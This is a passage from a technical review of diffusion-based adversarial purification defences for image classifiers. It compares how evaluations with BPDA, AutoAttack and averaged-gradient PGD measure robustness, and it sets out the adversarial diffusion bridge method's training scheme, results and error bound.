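Computing an exact gradient also takes a lot of memory. DiffPure's original evaluation avoided this with the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving an equation backwards through the process, but its accuracy depends on the numerical solver. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) instead uses a surrogate process that removes the same amount of noise in fewer steps. This shorter process fits in memory, so ordinary software can compute its gradient directly.

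This change alone lowered DiffPure's measured accuracy under PGD from 74.4% to 46.8% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Lee and Kim also compared types of attack. For the last column, they used 200 PGD steps and averaged the gradient over 20 runs at each step. ADP, another random purifier, comes from *Adversarial purification with Score-based generative models* (2021).

| Purifier | BPDA | AutoAttack | PGD with averaged gradients |
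|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 81.5% | 63.6% | 46.8% |
| ADP | 66.9% | 59.5% | 33.5% |
| GDMP | 75.6% | – | 24.1% |

AutoAttack overestimated DiffPure's accuracy by 17 points and ADP's by 26. One likely reason is that its PGD component adjusts the step size according to progress, which is hard to measure when the loss changes at random between runs. AToP's figures of 71% to 73% also come from AutoAttack, so they are not comparable with results from averaged PGD and may be too high by a similar amount.

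Running an attack for more steps does not correct an inaccurate gradient. *Adversarial purification with Score-based generative models* found that increasing BPDA, which approximates the purifier's gradient, from 40 steps to 100 lowered the accuracy of its purifier, ADP, by only 0.3 points. When Lee and Kim instead attacked ADP with gradients computed through the purifier, accuracy was 33 points lower than under BPDA.

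*ADBM* repeated the DiffPure test with full gradients, recomputing intermediate values to save memory. With 200 attack steps and 20 runs per step, accuracy under attack was 45.8%, down from 71.3% in DiffPure's original evaluation. Doubling the runs gave 45.6% and doubling the steps gave 46.2%, both within the measurement error, so a longer attack of the same kind is unlikely to do much better. A different search method still could, as DiffHammer's slightly lower figure for DiffPure suggests.

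*MANI-Pure* (2025) tested its purifier less thoroughly, with 10 attack steps and 10 runs per step, for a total of 100 gradients per image instead of 4,000.

An attacker who knew the purifier's random draws would not need to average over them, because the purifier would behave like a fixed function. *PurSAMERE* (Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier results for this case. With known draws, a version of DiffPure that adds noise throughout purification had 16.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and a version that adds it only at the start had 5.0%. Adversarial training of the diffusion model raised the first version's accuracy to only 17.1%, but the second's to 39.2%.

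Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that this attacker may be less realistic, since a defender can keep the draws secret and change them for every image. But the results show how much these purifiers depend on that secrecy, and that training through the purifier sometimes produces robustness that doesn't depend on it.

Purifiers without randomness avoid the problem of averaging. Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested image-compression programs as purifiers on ImageNet in *Keep It Real*, using attacks adapted to each one. The most robust were neural networks that replace lost detail with realistic texture. One of these, CRDR, gave a 50-layer classifier 34.5% accuracy against attacks of size 4/255, 21.2% at 8/255 and 8.0% at 16/255. With JPEG, accuracy was 5.2% at 4/255 and almost zero at the larger sizes.

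These compressors had no adversarial training, so they have no training limit for 16/255 to exceed. But the results show how quickly purification can fail as perturbations grow, even against a ten-step attack. Räber and colleagues argue that gradient masking does not explain the advantage of realistic compression, because the advantage remained when they attacked through a separate network trained to imitate the compressor. They also point out that Lee and Kim tested their improved purifier only with the attack that had broken DiffPure, and did not design an attack specifically for the new purifier.

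### The adversarial diffusion bridge

DiffPure has to add enough noise to drown out the perturbation without hiding the object in the image. The adversarial diffusion bridge model, ADBM, trains the diffusion network to remove the perturbation along with the noise, so that purification depends less on the amount of noise.

Let a_t be the share of the image's original variance left after t steps of adding noise, n the Gaussian noise, δ the adversarial perturbation and T the number of steps used for purification. During training, the network receives

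z_t = √a_t · (x + r_t δ) + √(1 − a_t) · n

with r_t = a_T(1 − a_t) / (a_t(1 − a_T))

The factor r_t is 1 at t = T and falls to 0 at t = 0, which makes a path, or bridge, from the noisy attacked image to the clean one. With the standard noise schedule and T = 100, an 8-level perturbation shrinks to 4.5 levels at t = 75, 2.1 at t = 50 and 0.6 at t = 25.

An ordinary diffusion network learns to predict n. ADBM's network learns to predict

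n + √(a_t / (1 − a_t)) · r_t δ

Subtracting √(1 − a_t) times this prediction from z_t leaves √a_t · x, a scaled copy of the clean image. When δ = 0, the formula is the one used in ordinary diffusion training, so training can start from an existing diffusion model. ADBM's fine-tuning takes 30,000 updates, about a tenth of the original training.

Each update works as follows:

1. Take a clean image, draw T uniformly between 100 and 200, and draw t and n.
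2. Form z_t, let the purifier estimate the clean image in a single move, and give that estimate to the classifier.
3. Change δ in three PGD steps to raise the classifier's loss, keeping t and n the same.
4. Update the purifier to predict the noise and the perturbation more accurately. The classifier stays fixed.

The attack's limit and step size are both 8/255, so one step can move a pixel from its clean value to the limit. Keeping t and n fixed during the attack makes the purifier a fixed function, so there is no need to average gradients. At test time, the purifier draws new noise for every image.

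The ablation suggests that the quality of the training attack matters. The full method had 47.7% accuracy at 8/255. Accuracy was 44.0% when the attack did not use the classifier, 44.3% when t changed during the attack and 43.7% when the noise changed. Each of these variants lost most of the full method's gain over DiffPure, which had 42.2%.

ADBM draws T at random rather than ε or k, but this has a related effect. Purification on CIFAR-10 starts at t = 100. In training, the image at t = 100 carries the full 8-level perturbation if T = 100, but only about 1.8 levels if T = 200. The network therefore learns to remove perturbations of several sizes at the same noise level. The ablation did not vary T, so it doesn't show how much this contributes.

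### ADBM's results

*ADBM* tested purifiers in front of a 70-layer CIFAR-10 classifier, using 200-step PGD with gradients averaged over 20 runs. The first row of the table shows an adversarially trained classifier without a purifier, tested with AutoAttack. Its training data included about 50 million generated images.

| Defence | Clean | L∞, 8/255 | L1, 12 | L2, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained classifier | 93.3% | 70.7% | 8.5% | 29.0% |
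| DiffPure | 92.5% | 42.2% | 44.3% | 60.8% |
| ADBM | 91.9% | 47.7% | 49.6% | 63.3% |

The extra training raised accuracy by 5.5 points on the attack type used in training and by 5.3 and 2.5 points on the other two. The purifiers' robust accuracies have standard deviations of about 1 to 2 points, so the smallest gain is uncertain. The adversarially trained classifier was still 23 points more accurate under the L∞ attack, but it was much less robust to the L1 and L2 attacks.

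As in the AToP tests, the unseen attacks differ in shape from the training attack and are no larger in total size. A full-size training perturbation can have an L1 size of 96, eight times the test limit. It is still unknown whether ADBM withstands L∞ perturbations above 8/255.

ADBM's advantage over DiffPure also depends on the attack. In tests by Collaert and colleagues, ADBM did worse than DiffPure under the DiffHammer attack. Those tests used a smaller classifier, so they don't directly contradict the ADBM paper's results, but an attack that searches better may remove the advantage.

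ADBM and DiffPure perform similarly against attacks designed without the purifier in mind. On SVHN, with perturbations made on an undefended classifier, ADBM had 92.9% accuracy and DiffPure had 91.5%, while the best of three adversarially trained classifiers had 88.6%. Training through the purifier is meant to help against an attacker who knows about it, so these results are weak evidence of whether the extra training worked.

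The paper also proves a limit on the purifier's error. If the training loss is at most d, the expected squared distance between the purified image and the clean one is at most

d · T(1 − a_T) / a_T

for purification in a single move. With the standard schedule and T = 100, the multiplier is about 11.5. A loss of zero would mean perfect purification. But the loss must be small for the perturbation that the attacker actually uses, and training measures it only on perturbations that a three-step attack finds. A low training loss therefore gives no guarantee against a more thorough search or a larger ε.

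Cutting ADBM's denoising steps from five to one lowered its accuracy under the L∞ attack only slightly, from 47.7% to 45.7%, still above DiffPure's 43.0% with one step. Using fewer steps saves computation, because each step needs another run of a large network.

Computing time also limits adversarial training of diffusion purifiers. Lin and colleagues took 144 minutes to generate 1,000 images and fine-tune a diffusion model on them, compared with 62 seconds for their GAN. ADBM saves much of this time by attacking a one-step estimate of the clean image instead of the full purification process.

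### Training the purifier and classifier together

No published experiment appears to have tested whether training a purifier and a classifier together on clean and attacked images, with both ε and the step count drawn at random, extends their robustness to perturbations above the training range.

Lin and colleagues describe an earlier approach that trained both the purifier and the classifier, which they say made training slow. That approach kept ε and the number of steps fixed and computed its training attacks on the classifier alone. Lin and colleagues also placed AToP in front of an adversarially trained classifier, with the two trained separately. This raised robust accuracy further but lowered clean accuracy.

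Hoang and colleagues adapted the classifier to the purifier by training it on equal parts original and purified clean images, without adversarial examples. They also fixed the purifier's random draws. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, their most robust version had 85.7% clean accuracy, 84.2% under an attack that ignored the purifier and 69.1% under 20 steps of BPDA. The 69.1% should be checked with an attack that uses gradients through the purifier, since BPDA overestimated the accuracy of ADP, DiffPure and GDMP by 33 to 52 points.

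Training the purifier and classifier together would let the classifier stop relying on patterns that the purifier cannot protect. But if both trained only on the classification loss, a purifier without randomness would just be extra layers at the front of a larger classifier, and random perturbation sizes would have the same limits as in ordinary adversarial training. Adding a loss term that compares the purified image with the clean one gives small perturbations a separate purpose, because the purifier has to learn how much to remove.

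An experiment could separate these effects by training one pair of networks at a fixed 8/255 and another at random sizes up to 8/255, with the same architectures, loss and share of clean examples. Each attack's steps would have to be large enough to reach its ε. The test attacks would need to use gradients through both networks, at sizes such as 8/255, 12/255 and 16/255. A third pair trained at a fixed 16/255 would show whether random sizes have any benefit that a larger fixed size does not.
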